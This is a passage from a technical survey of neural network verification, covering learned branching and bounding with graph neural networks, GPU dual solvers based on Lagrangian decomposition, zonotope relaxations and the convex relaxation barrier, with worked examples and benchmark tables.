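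The sorting puts BaBSR at a disadvantage in the hard group, so these figures exaggerate the GNN's advantage. A different rule that was only as good as BaBSR overall, but had different weaknesses, would probably also have done better than BaBSR on these properties.

Two other comparisons suggest that most of the gain is real. The GNN was faster than BaBSR on the easy and medium properties, where the sorting favours BaBSR. It also beat MIPplanet by a wide margin on the hard properties, and the choice of those properties did not depend on either method.

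The GNN trained on Base worked on Wide and Deep without retraining. Lu and Kumar report that it cut both the time and the number of splits by roughly 50% across the networks. The linear programs take longer on the larger networks, especially Deep, so each search makes fewer splits within the time limit. These tests therefore provide less evidence about how the GNN behaves far down a tree.

A GNN trained on CIFAR-10 performed badly on networks for MNIST digits, so a user with a different kind of network may have to generate labels and train again. The three CIFAR-10 networks also share a training method and a kind of input, and their layers are similar. Success on the Wide and Deep networks is therefore evidence that the GNN can handle a change in network size, but not that it has learned a rule for ReLU networks in general.

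### Learned bounds

A better branching rule reduces the number of subproblems but not the time spent on each, most of which went into solving linear programs. Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar therefore trained a second GNN to compute lower bounds. It outputs multipliers for the constraints of the relaxation. A dual bound is valid for any values of the multipliers, so a badly trained GNN can make the bound loose but not invalid.

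One of the small networks used to explain TwinStream shows why this is safe. Its input x is between −2 and 2, and its output is a − b + 0.5, where a and b both equal max(x, 0). For a, the Wong–Kolter bound may use any line αx with α between 0 and 1. For b it uses the upper side of the triangle, (x + 2)/2. The output is then at least (α − ½)x − 0.5, whose minimum is:

−0.5 − 2|α − ½|

The best choice is α = ½, which gives a bound of −0.5. If a learned model output 0.7 instead, the bound would be −0.9, which is worse but still correct. A large network has thousands of such values to set at once, and an ordinary solver needs many steps to find good ones. The GNN is meant to get close in fewer steps by using what it learned on other problems.

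DeepMind researchers had already trained networks to predict dual values in 2018. Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar combined a learned bound and a learned branching rule in one verifier. Each GNN alone reduced verification time, and using both worked best, taking about half the time and half the splits of several leading methods on their convolutional networks. Their version of the benchmark was harder than earlier ones, so its times can't be compared directly with those in the 2020 paper. BaBSR's timeout rates on Wide and Deep also differ between the two papers.

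### Learned attacks

A GNN could also take over the remaining part of branch-and-bound, the search for upper bounds, where an input with a low enough value is a counterexample. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Jaeckle and Kumar trained a GNN, AdvGNN, to attack image classifiers. AdvGNN is a separate attack, and they left using it inside a complete verifier to future work.

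A standard attack named PGD (projected gradient descent) starts from a random picture in the permitted set. It repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the wrong label's score relative to the right one's:

new x = Π(x + α·d)

Here d is a direction, α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has passed its limit back to that limit. PGD takes d from the sign of the gradient, so each pixel moves up or down by the same amount, regardless of its importance. AdvGNN replaces d with the output of a GNN whose nodes contain the gradient, the intermediate bounds and information from a solved relaxation. Jaeckle and Kumar prove that AdvGNN can reproduce PGD exactly with suitable parameters, so training can only widen the choice of directions.

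Training needs no strong-branching labels. Each training run takes 40 steps and sums the attack's progress over them, weighting each step at 0.9 times the one before. The last step has less than 2% of the weight of the first, which encourages the GNN to find adversarial examples quickly.

Jaeckle and Kumar built a test set in which every property is false, almost the reverse of the verification benchmark. For each image, they used compute-intensive PGD searches to find the smallest ε at which an adversarial example turned up. The networks have the same Base, Wide and Deep designs as before, but they were trained with a different method, so their weights differ. With 100 seconds per image, the closest competitor was MI-FGSM+, a gradient-sign attack with momentum and random restarts.

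| Network | MI-FGSM+, average time | MI-FGSM+, failed | AdvGNN, average time | AdvGNN, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40.4 s | 27.1% | 13.5 s | 9.4% |
| Wide | 31.1 s | 20.5% | 24.1 s | 18.5% |
| Deep | 60.6 s | 47.9% | 51.7 s | 43.2% |

PGD failed on at least 75% of the images for each network. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in time of more than 65%, holds against MI-FGSM+ only on Base, the network AdvGNN was trained on. The reduction was 23% on Wide and 15% on Deep, and the Deep result came after 15 minutes of extra training on 300 images from that network. AdvGNN transferred better on an easier version of the set, with ε larger by 0.001 and a 20-second limit, where it reduced the number of failures by more than 65% on both larger networks.

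### Reinforcement learning in Marabou

Strong branching ranks splits only by their immediate improvement, so it can choose a split that leads to a bigger tree than one that would make later splits more effective. A GNN that imitates strong branching has the same limitation. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the eventual consequences of its choices, and added it to the verifier Marabou.

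Their agent receives the bounds and state of each candidate ReLU, the scores that several hand-designed rules give it, and general facts such as the depth of the tree. It chooses a ReLU and which of its two states to try first. When the search below that split is complete, the agent receives a penalty:

R = −(splits made) / (2ᵏ − 1)

Here k is the number of ReLUs that were ambiguous before the split, and 2ᵏ − 1 is the number of splits in a full tree over them. A split that quickly leads to a proof has a penalty close to zero.

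The formula makes choices at different depths comparable, but it gives little guidance near the top of the tree. With 40 ambiguous ReLUs, a full tree has about a trillion splits. A search that needs 100 splits and one that needs 10,000 both receive penalties smaller than one ten-millionth, so the agent can hardly distinguish them. Most of the useful signal must come from splits lower in the tree or from imitation.

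An agent trained from scratch gave no improvement, so Swisa and Katz first trained theirs on 5,000 splits with demonstrations from the hand-designed rules. The agent then chose 40,000 more splits itself, gradually relying less on the demonstrations. Training took about two hours per agent.

The tests used the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with a time limit of one hour per problem. One agent handled the original safety properties across 45 networks, and another handled robustness on a single network. Every method used Pseudo-Impact, one of Marabou's own rules, for the first three splits.

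| Rule | Safety, solved of 170 | Safety, average time | Robustness, solved of 2,970 | Robustness, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

Polarity selects ReLUs whose bounds are most evenly balanced around zero. It needs no training or backward pass, yet the agent was only 6% faster than Polarity on robustness and 10% faster on the safety properties. Swisa and Katz's largest figure, a 56% reduction, comes from the comparison with Pseudo-Impact, the weakest of the four. The agent also used more solver iterations than Polarity in both tests, although Swisa and Katz claim a substantial reduction.

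When there are many problems, even a small saving on each can make up for two hours of training. Compared with Polarity, the agent saved almost four hours in total on the safety properties and about 17 hours on robustness. The robustness figure may be slightly inflated. Swisa and Katz say they trained on about 5% of the 3,000 problems and tested on the rest, which should leave about 2,850, but their results cover 2,970. Either the training set was smaller than they state or they also tested on some of the training problems.

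The Oxford GNN and Swisa and Katz's Marabou agent both learn the branching rule itself, although Swisa and Katz cite this as what distinguishes their work. Lu and Kumar trained the Oxford GNN on one-step improvements, whereas Swisa and Katz try to train their agent on whole subtrees. The GNN also transferred to convolutional networks with twice as many ReLUs, while the agent was tested only on networks with 300 ReLUs and the same layout. Swisa and Katz leave transfer between different designs to future work.

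### Why hand-designed rules remain in use

α,β-CROWN still chooses splits by hand-designed rules, as do the standard versions of Marabou. The Oxford group itself changed course within about a year of the ICLR paper. For BaDNB, De Palma and colleagues designed a cheaper rule that they describe as "strongly competitive" with the GNN, "without its training costs".

Faster bounds probably did the most to weaken the case for learning to branch. When each bound required solving a linear program, predicting the result of a split took far less computation than calculating it. Once a GPU could compute many approximate bounds at the same time, a verifier could shortlist a few ReLUs and try splitting each one. This gave it computed bounds for the property it was verifying, instead of predictions learned from other properties, and required no labels.

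Hand-designed rules are also easier to extend to new kinds of network. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduces the BBPS rule, which estimates the bound after a split by using a shortcut to pass the split's effect directly to the inputs. The rule works for activation functions other than the ReLU, for which the verifier must choose both which neuron to split and where to cut the curve. The paper describes earlier rules, including the Oxford GNN, as more restrictive because they mostly assume a ReLU cut at zero. To cover a new activation function, the GNN would need different features and new strong-branching labels, while BBPS needs only linear bounds on the function.

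A learned rule is most likely to save more time than its training takes when someone has to verify thousands of properties of the same network, as in Swisa and Katz's robustness tests. Competition problems come from many unrelated networks, each with only a few properties and a time limit of minutes, which leaves little opportunity to make up the training time. The lack of learned rules in the winning tools is therefore weak evidence about how well such rules would work for a company that repeatedly checks one system.

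## Lagrangian decomposition: computing bounds on a GPU

The Oxford group replaced the linear-programming solver inside branch-and-bound with its own in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020). The new solver divides the triangle relaxation into small pieces that simple formulas can solve. A GPU can evaluate these formulas for hundreds of subproblems at once. The bounds are usually a little looser than the linear program's, but the verifier computes so many more per second that it finishes sooner.

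### The cost of a linear program

In the group's 2020 tests, BaBSR with Gurobi took about 1.2 seconds per subproblem on the Base network, 4.6 seconds on Wide and 10 seconds on Deep. Gurobi ran on a single CPU core and processed subproblems one at a time. It also could not exploit the structure of convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in an image. A general solver works with the full matrix, which repeats those weights for each position.

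Stopping the solver early does not help much. Bunel and colleagues point out that most methods based on linear programming give a valid bound only once they reach the optimum. The dual simplex method in Gurobi gives valid bounds along the way, but each step takes so long that stopping early leaves a poor bound. The Wong–Kolter bound needs only one backward pass, but it can be much too loose. The group wanted a method that starts with such a bound and keeps improving it for as long as the user allows.

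### Dividing the relaxation by layer

Lagrangian decomposition, also known as variable splitting, is a technique from the 1980s for large optimisation problems whose parts share only some of their variables. A neural network suits it well, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. The derivation has four steps:

1. Group the constraints by layer. One group contains the limits on the inputs and the first linear layer. Each of the others contains the triangles of one layer of ReLUs and the linear layer that follows.
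2. Neighbouring groups share only the ReLU inputs x̂, so give each group its own copy. The "computed" copy is what the previous linear layer produces, and the "used" copy is what the ReLU receives.
3. Require the two copies to be equal. The problem is still the same linear program.
4. Drop this requirement and charge for disagreement instead, by adding ρ · (used − computed) to the output for every hidden ReLU. The number ρ is a multiplier, and it may be positive or negative.

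For a network with output y, this gives the dual function:

q(ρ) = min [ y + sum of ρ · (used − computed) ]

Every choice of ρ gives a valid lower bound. When the real network runs on any permitted input, both copies equal the true x̂, so the added terms are zero and the expression equals the true y. The minimisation covers this case along with many impossible ones, so its result cannot be higher than y.

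Without the equality requirement, the groups no longer affect one another, and each has an exact solution:

- **Inputs.** The expression is linear in the inputs, so each input goes to its lower or upper limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The solution is a corner of the input box.
- **Ambiguous ReLUs.** Each one minimises ρx̂ − cx over its triangle, where c comes from the multipliers and weights of the next layer. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, so the minimum is the smallest of ρl, 0 and (ρ − c)u.
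- **Fixed ReLUs.** The triangle shrinks to a line segment, and only its two ends need checking.

These calculations closely resemble those used to run and train a network. To find c for a whole layer, the solver multiplies the next layer's multipliers by that layer's weights, as in the backward pass that computes gradients during training. To find the computed copies, it applies a linear layer, as in a forward pass. The group could therefore write the solver in PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library, and use PyTorch's fast GPU code for convolutions. The solver processes many subproblems together, as training does with pictures.

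The method also works for other input sets and activation functions. If the inputs lie in a ball instead of a box, the minimum is at the point on the ball's surface furthest in the direction that lowers the objective. (Both versions of the paper leave the first layer's weights out of the formula for this point.) For the sigmoid, the convex hull has curved edges, so the minimum may lie partway along a curve. The solver finds that point using a quadratic equation.

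### Bounds for the running example

In the running example, y = −a − b, with â = x₁ + x₂, b̂ = x₁ − x₂ and inputs between −2 and 2. Both ReLUs have l = −4 and u = 4. With multipliers ρₐ and ρ_b, the dual function is the sum of three pieces:

- inputs: −2|ρₐ + ρ_b| − 2|ρₐ − ρ_b|
- ReLU a: the smallest of −4ρₐ, 0 and 4ρₐ − 4
- ReLU b: the smallest of −4ρ_b, 0 and 4ρ_b − 4

| (ρₐ, ρ_b) | Inputs | ReLU a | ReLU b | Bound on y |
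|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| (¼, ¼) | −1 | −3 | −3 | −7 |
| (½, ½) | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| (1, 1) | −4 | −4 | −4 | −12 |

When both multipliers are 0, the objective does not penalize disagreement. Each ReLU uses an input of 4 regardless of x₁ and x₂, and the bound is −8, as in interval arithmetic. The multipliers (½, ½) give −6, which is the linear program's optimum. The multipliers (1, 1) give −12, which is valid but useless because it is looser than the interval bound.

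### The supergradient solver

The solver has to find multipliers that make q as high as possible. The function q is concave, but it has sharp edges where its gradient does not exist. A supergradient takes the gradient's place there, and in this problem it is simply the disagreement between the copies. Each step is:

ρ ← ρ + α · (used − computed)

Here α is the step size. If a ReLU uses a larger input than the previous layer computed, the step raises ρ, which increases the penalty on the excess.

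At ρ = (0, 0), both used copies are 4. All inputs are equally good for the input piece, so suppose the solver takes x = (0, 0), which makes both computed copies 0. The disagreement is (4, 4), so a step of size 1/8 moves ρ to (½, ½) and raises the bound from −8 to −6.

A step does not always improve the bound. If the solver had taken x = (2, 2) instead, the same step would have led to (0, ½), where the bound is still −8. A second step of size 1/8 from (½, ½) can also overshoot to (¾, ¾), where the bound is −9. The group therefore reduced the step size over time and used Adam, a common training method that adapts the step for each variable. A user can stop at any point and still have a valid bound.

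### The proximal solver

The group's other solver adds a penalty on the squared disagreement:

y + sum of ρ · (used − computed) + sum of (used − computed)² / (2η)

It minimises this expression over both copies, adds (used − computed)/η to each multiplier, and repeats, where the constant η controls how fast the multipliers change. In the running example with η = 8, exact minimisation first gives used copies of 4 and computed copies of 2, so both multipliers rise by ¼. The second round does the same, bringing the multipliers to (½, ½), where all the copies equal 2 and the multipliers stop changing. The successive bounds are −8, −7 and −6. Unlike the supergradient solver, this one converges to the optimum without a shrinking step size.

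The squared term links the pieces again, so the minimisation no longer has a simple formula. The solver uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which replaces the penalty with a linear approximation. It minimises this approximation by solving the corner problems described above, then moves part of the way from its current point towards the corner it finds. The original expression is quadratic along that line, so a formula gives the best distance to move. The solver treats one layer at a time, and the group allowed only two rounds through the network before each update of ρ.

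The final bound is valid even if the minimisation is inexact, because the solver evaluates q(ρ) exactly at the end. The user has to choose η. A large value makes the minimisation easier but makes the changes in ρ smaller.

### The 2018 dual

Dvijotham, Kohli and colleagues had already used supergradient steps to bound networks in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018). Their dual has two multipliers for each hidden ReLU. The multiplier μ penalizes violations of the preceding linear layer's equation, and λ penalizes violations of x = max(x̂, 0). The ReLU's output can therefore be inconsistent with its input, whereas the decomposition keeps the pair inside the triangle.

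De Palma and colleagues, in the extended 2021 version of the paper, state the relationship between the two duals precisely:

- With the best multipliers, both give the optimum of the triangle relaxation.
- For any μ and λ, setting ρ = μ in the decomposition gives a bound at least as high as the 2018 dual's.
- The two bounds are equal if λ follows from μ by a backward pass, in which each layer's λ is the next layer's μ multiplied by its weights.

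In the running example, let μ = (½, ½). If both λs are 1, the value computed by the backward pass, the 2018 dual also gives −6. If both are ½, it gives −10, because the minimum now pairs a ReLU input of −4 with an output of 4. The decomposition rules out such pairs, so it searches a smaller set of multipliers that always contains the best ones. The proof uses the fact that minimising two expressions separately never gives a higher total than minimising their sum.

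De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that Salman and colleagues wrote down a similar restriction on λ in 2019 but did not study whether it helps a solver. The theorem compares bounds at the same multipliers, not after the same computing time. A step on the decomposition takes longer than a step on the 2018 dual, so the theorem alone does not show which solver is better in practice.

### Starting from a propagation-based bound

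The solver can take its initial ρ from a propagation-based bound instead of starting at zero. Every such bound for a ReLU network corresponds to a particular ρ. For each ReLU, ρ is the coefficient of x̂ in the backward pass with its sign reversed. In the running example, the Wong–Kolter pass gave y ≥ −½(â + 4) − ½(b̂ + 4), so ρ = (½, ½), and the solver would start at the optimum.

On the small TwinStream network, the solver can improve the bound from CROWN, another propagation-based method. The network's output is a − b + 0.5, where a and b both equal max(x, 0) and x is between −2 and 2. CROWN always uses a lower line with slope 0 or 1. Here the slope is 1, which gives a bound of −1.5 and multipliers of (−1, ½). One supergradient step of size ¼ can move the multipliers to (−½, ½), which raises the bound to −0.5, the linear program's optimum.

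Bunel and colleagues started from the Wong–Kolter bound, and the 2021 version starts from CROWN, which is usually tighter. Within branch-and-bound, each new subproblem starts from its parent's multipliers. In the running example, suppose the verifier splits on a and keeps ρ = (½, ½). The "on" half then has a bound of −6, which is already its optimum. The "off" half also starts at −6, but lowering ρₐ to 0 raises its bound to −4.

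### Tests of the bounds alone

To compare the solvers without branching, De Palma and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with the Wide design and 6,244 ReLUs. They trained it on adversarial examples with ε = 8/255 and tested it with ε = 12/255. For each test picture, they computed upper bounds on the margin between the right label and each of the nine wrong ones. A robustness proof needs lower bounds, so the experiment measures how close each method comes to the linear program's optimum, not how many pictures are provably safe.

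They chose the number of steps so that the three iterative solvers (the 2018 dual, the supergradient solver and the proximal solver) took the same average time, and they repeated the comparison for three time budgets. The iterative solvers ran on one GPU, and Gurobi ran on four CPU cores.

The one-pass methods were about a thousand times faster than the iterative solvers. CROWN's bounds were much tighter on average than Wong and Kolter's, but some were very loose. A few steps of an iterative solver removed the worst of these, and more steps brought the average much closer to the optimum. Gurobi was extremely slow, and giving it a time limit made its bounds much worse without noticeably shortening its running time.

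The supergradient solver consistently gave tighter bounds than the 2018 dual, although both used Adam with the same settings, and the proximal solver was better still on average. De Palma and colleagues also ran the 2018 dual to the end, then inserted its μ into the decomposition. This never made a bound worse, as the theorem guarantees, and usually tightened it. Using the decomposition from the start worked better in most cases. The advantage was larger on a network without adversarial training, where the 2018 dual still gave rather loose bounds for some images after 1,040 steps.

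De Palma and colleagues present these results as plots, but *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) later gave times for the proximal solver. The solver took 1.5 seconds to compute a bound on a CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs, and the linear program took 6.2. The difference was far greater when they bounded every hidden unit as well as the output. On an MNIST network with 5,196 ReLUs, this took the proximal solver 15 seconds and the linear program 2,132, and the proximal solver's bounds were only slightly looser. Bounding a whole layer benefits most from a GPU, which can solve the layer's thousands of independent problems in parallel.

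### The same bounds inside branch-and-bound

De Palma and colleagues then put each bounding method into BaBSR and left the branching rule unchanged. They tested the methods on 100 properties for each of the three networks in Lu and Kumar's benchmark, with a one-hour limit. The GPU methods handled 200 or 300 subproblems at a time, and Gurobi used six CPU cores. The table gives the average time per property, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

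| Lower bound | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,352 s (25%) | 1,237 s (17%) | 783 s (7%) |
| Better of Wong–Kolter and CROWN | 2,418 s (66%) | 3,043 s (84%) | 2,055 s (53%) |
| 2018 dual | 813 s (20%) | 639 s (13%) | 257 s (4%) |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 776 s (19%) | 562 s (12%) | 229 s (3%) |
| Decomposition, proximal | 809 s (20%) | 499 s (10%) | 207 s (3%) |

Looser bounds lead to a larger search. On Base, the proximal version visited an average of 166,478 subproblems per property, compared with 7,014 for the Gurobi version. The proximal version still took only 60% as long, because it processed each subproblem about 40 times as fast.

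Most of the improvement came from replacing Gurobi with a dual solver on a GPU, rather than from the decomposition itself. The 2018 dual alone reduced the average time by 40% on Base, 48% on Wide and 67% on Deep. Switching from that dual to the decomposition's proximal solver saved about a further 20% on Wide and Deep, but less than 1% on Base.

The speedup over Gurobi also depends on the hardware. In the 2020 paper, where Gurobi had one core, the proximal version was 4.3 times as fast on Base, 3.3 times on Wide and 7.8 times on Deep. In the 2021 paper, where Gurobi had six cores, the speedups were 1.7, 2.5 and 3.8. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the two papers used different selections of properties and timeouts hide some of the difference.

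The one-pass bounds did badly even though they need little computation. On Base, the verifier that used them took about 3.3 milliseconds per subproblem, compared with 4.9 for the proximal version. Much of that time probably went into work that both versions shared, such as updating the intermediate bounds, so a faster final bound saved little. De Palma and colleagues add that a one-pass method starts from scratch on every subproblem, while a dual solver continues from the multipliers it already has.

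### General-purpose solvers on GPUs

Solving linear programs on a GPU was unusual when the Oxford group wrote its solvers, but general-purpose solvers now run on GPUs too. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, a solver that alternates between updating a problem's variables and its multipliers. The GPU versions of PDLP have shown promising results, although researchers had long thought methods of this kind were too inaccurate for general use.

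*H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) extends the approach to also prove that a linear program has no solution. Branch-and-bound could use such proofs to discard impossible combinations of ReLU states. The paper's new benchmark of infeasible and unbounded problems comes from a general library of integer programs, so it does not show how the solver would compare with one written for neural networks.

Exact solvers on CPUs remain useful for some problems. *Fit-LRP* (2026) describes a method for checking the safety of cyber-physical systems. The method uses linear programming on a CPU to optimise its final bound exactly. The tighter bound greatly reduces the number of subproblems, and the method can beat leading GPU verifiers on some of the hardest properties. It does not yet run on a GPU, and the paper leaves it to future work to combine the exact final bounds with intermediate bounds computed on a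 GPU.

Other recent verifiers similarly pass multipliers backwards through the network, but for different linear programs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) derives a rule for doing this when the property compares a network's behaviour on several inputs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds constraints that link several neurons and gives each constraint its own multiplier.

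### Zonotopes and the limit of the triangle relaxation

A solver for the triangle relaxation cannot get a better bound than the relaxation's optimum, however long it runs. In the running example, that optimum is −6 and the true minimum is −4, so no choice of ρ can prove that y > −5. To prove it, the verifier has to split the problem or change the relaxation.

Jordan and colleagues kept the decomposition but changed the set of values allowed at each layer. The Oxford solvers bound each ReLU input separately, so the allowed values form a box and the solvers treat the ReLUs as independent. Jordan and colleagues replaced the box with a zonotope, the set of all points c + Ey, where c is the centre, E is a matrix and every entry of y lies between −1 and 1. A box is a zonotope whose E is diagonal. Other choices of E can represent that two ReLU inputs tend to rise together, or that one tends to rise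 as the other falls.

In the running example, the box allows â = b̂ = 4, but the pairs (â, b̂) the network can actually produce form a diamond, a zonotope with corners at (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 0) and (0, −4). Inside it, max(â, 0) + max(b̂, 0) is at most 4, so with both multipliers at 0 the bound is −4. This is the true minimum, and it proves the property without any splits. The method is exact here because the network has only one hidden layer with two ReLUs.

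The improvement makes each piece harder to solve. Minimising over a box takes one small calculation per ReLU, but Jordan and colleagues prove that minimising over a zonotope is as hard as verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard. Their algorithm, ZonoDual, therefore divides each layer's ReLUs into pairs. Each pair gives a two-dimensional zonotope, which has few enough corners and axis crossings for a GPU to check them all. After about 1,000 steps on the multipliers, ZonoDual merges the pairs in the last layer into groups of up to 20 and solves them with an integer-programming solver.

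A test on one MNIST network shows why ZonoDual leaves the larger groups until the end. Fifty steps with the integer-programming solver took about 150 seconds and raised the bound by 0.8. A single evaluation with larger groups then took 8 seconds and raised it by 5.3.

Jordan and colleagues also measured how many MNIST pictures each method could prove robust without branching, using CROWN results from an earlier paper:

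| Network | ε | CROWN | Oxford proximal solver | ZonoDual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5×100 | 0.026 | 16.0% | 19.8% | 28.5% |
| Fully connected, 8×100 | 0.026 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| Fully connected, 5×200 | 0.015 | 29.2% | 33.2% | 41.8% |
| Fully connected, 8×200 | 0.015 | 25.9% | 27.4% | 29.7% |
| Small convolutional | 0.12 | 15.8% | 16.6% | 52.6% |

The proximal solver proved at most four percentage points more than CROWN's single pass. If its bounds were as close to the optimum here as in the other tests, most of the remaining failures came from the triangle relaxation, so a better solver would not have prevented them. ZonoDual's advantage was largest on the convolutional network, where it took 38 seconds per picture, compared with 6 for the proximal solver.

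Jordan and colleagues say that ZonoDual is faster and tighter than linear programming, but the time saving depends on the task. ZonoDual was faster when they bounded every hidden unit, with the proximal solver supplying the initial limits. On the larger MNIST network, this took 52 seconds instead of 2,132. ZonoDual was slower on that network when they bounded only the output, taking 10.9 seconds compared with 4.8 for the linear program.

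Branching is also an alternative to computing tighter bounds. β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with ReLU splits, proved 72.7% of the pictures robust on the convolutional network in 7 seconds each. ZonoDual could also be used with branching, but Jordan and colleagues doubt it would outperform β-CROWN, because a search may need millions of bounds and ZonoDual takes much longer to compute each one.

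## Tighter relaxations and the convex barrier

Without branching, a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately can do no better than the optimum of the triangle relaxation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, called this limit the convex relaxation barrier and measured how much it matters. In 2021 the Oxford group published GPU solvers for a stronger relaxation. With it, the share of Base properties that timed out fell from 19% to 7%.

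### The barrier

Salman and colleagues consider every method that replaces each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. These methods include linear programs like Planet's, propagation methods like CROWN, and the dual methods of Wong and Kolter and of Dvijotham and colleagues. For a ReLU, the tightest such bounds form the triangle relaxation. The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues has the same optimum as this relaxation, and Salman and colleagues prove a matching result for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh.

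To find out how much the barrier limits verification in practice, they computed the best bound it allows. This required solving linear programs for all the intermediate bounds as well as for the output, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 CPU machines. The table gives limits on the robust error of MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units. Robust error is the share of test pictures that the network misclassifies or can be made to misclassify by a change of at most ε.

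| Training | ε | Errors found by PGD attack | Upper limit, integer programming | Upper limit, best triangle bound | Upper limit, Wong–Kolter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Wong–Kolter | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the second row, the best triangle bound leaves 61.6% of the pictures unproven, although integer programming shows that at most 34.4% are real errors. The relaxation therefore accounts for at least 27 percentage points. The gap is small in the last row because the training method targets this kind of bound.

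Branch-and-bound eventually gets past the barrier, but a tighter relaxation could make the tree much smaller, which helps if each bound does not take too long to compute.

### A ReLU together with its inputs

The triangle depends only on x̂, the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and not on the individual inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how loose the triangle can be as a result. The ReLU a in the running example is one case of it, where a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and both inputs lie between −2 and 2.

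At (2, −2) the inputs sum to 0, so the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 2. The convex hull of a as a function of both inputs allows only 0 there, because (2, −2) is a corner of the input square and no corner is an average of other points in the square. For a ReLU that sums an even number n of such inputs, the triangle's error at a corner where they sum to 0 would be n.

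Anderson and colleagues therefore take the convex hull of the ReLU and the linear function before it as a single unit. One of the resulting constraints on a is:

a ≤ x₂ + 2

This inequality always holds because a is either 0 or x₁ + x₂, with x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≥ −2. By the same reasoning, b ≤ 2 − x₂. Adding the two gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4. One linear program therefore proves that y > −5 without branching. The triangle relaxation gave a lower bound of −6, so the proof needed a tree of five nodes.

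For the general form, suppose x̂ is the sum of wᵢxᵢ plus a bias β, where each weight is positive and each xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. (If a weight is negative, Lᵢ and Uᵢ change places.) Let δ be the big-M variable, with fractions allowed. Every subset I of the inputs gives one constraint:

x ≤ (sum over I of wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − δ))) + (sum over the other inputs of wᵢUᵢδ) + βδ

The empty subset and the full one give the two upper limits of the big-M encoding. The subset containing only x₂ gives a ≤ x₂ + 2(1 − δ) + 2δ, which is the constraint above.

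A ReLU with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these constraints. Most units in the second layer of the Base network have 128 inputs, so each of those units has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, constraints. A solver cannot simply discard most of the constraints in advance, because Anderson and colleagues prove that under mild conditions each one forms a face of the relaxation.

It can, however, find the one that its current solution violates most. Each input contributes one term to the right-hand side, and the terms don't affect one another. The procedure computes each input's term both ways, inside I and outside it, and keeps the smaller, so n comparisons are enough to search all 2ⁿ subsets. In the running example, one solution of the triangle relaxation is at (2, 0), with a = b = 3 and δ = ¾ for both ReLUs. The terms for a are:

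| Input | Term if in I | Term if not in I |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 2 + 2 · ¼ = 2.5 | 2 · ¾ = 1.5 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0 + 2 · ¼ = 0.5 | 2 · ¾ = 1.5 |

The smaller terms add up to 2, so the procedure picks the subset {x₂} and finds that a should be at most 2 instead of 3. For b it picks b ≤ 2 − x₂, and these two constraints prove the property.

A solver can add the most violated constraints, solve the linear program again and repeat. Anderson and colleagues found that a few rounds of this could speed up Gurobi on MNIST verification problems by orders of magnitude.

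*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes the same relaxation without δ. It emphasises that the relaxation passes the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time, so a verifier need not work out how different ReLUs interact. In the running example, neither new constraint uses information about the other ReLU.

In its original form, however, the relaxation can be looser than the triangle, because it uses interval bounds for x̂ even when the verifier has computed tighter ones. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) construct a network with two hidden layers for which the relaxation gives a bound of −1.29 and the triangle gives −1.23. They avoid the problem by keeping the big-M constraints, with the tighter values of l and u, alongside the new constraints.

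### Active Set

The Oxford group's solvers attach multipliers to the constraints, as its earlier GPU solvers did. The full problem then has exponentially many multipliers. Since the bound is valid for any multipliers that aren't negative, a solver can leave almost all of them at zero and never store them. The group presented the first solver, Active Set, at the ICLR conference in 2021. It works as follows:

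1. Run 500 steps using only the big-M constraints, which gives a bound for the triangle relaxation.
2. Minimise over the network's variables with the multipliers fixed. Each hidden variable goes to its lower or upper limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient.
3. Find the most violated new constraint for each ReLU at that minimum, and add its multiplier to the active set.
4. Raise the multipliers of violated constraints, lower those of satisfied ones, and reset any negative multiplier to zero.
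5. Repeat the minimisation and the update, adding new constraints every 450 steps, up to a total of seven per ReLU.

The choice in step 3 also raises the bound fastest at first, because the rate at which the bound rises with a multiplier equals the violation of that multiplier's constraint.

In the running example, suppose only the two new constraints have multipliers, p and q. The bound is the minimum of

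−a − b + p(a − x₂ − 2) + q(b + x₂ − 2)

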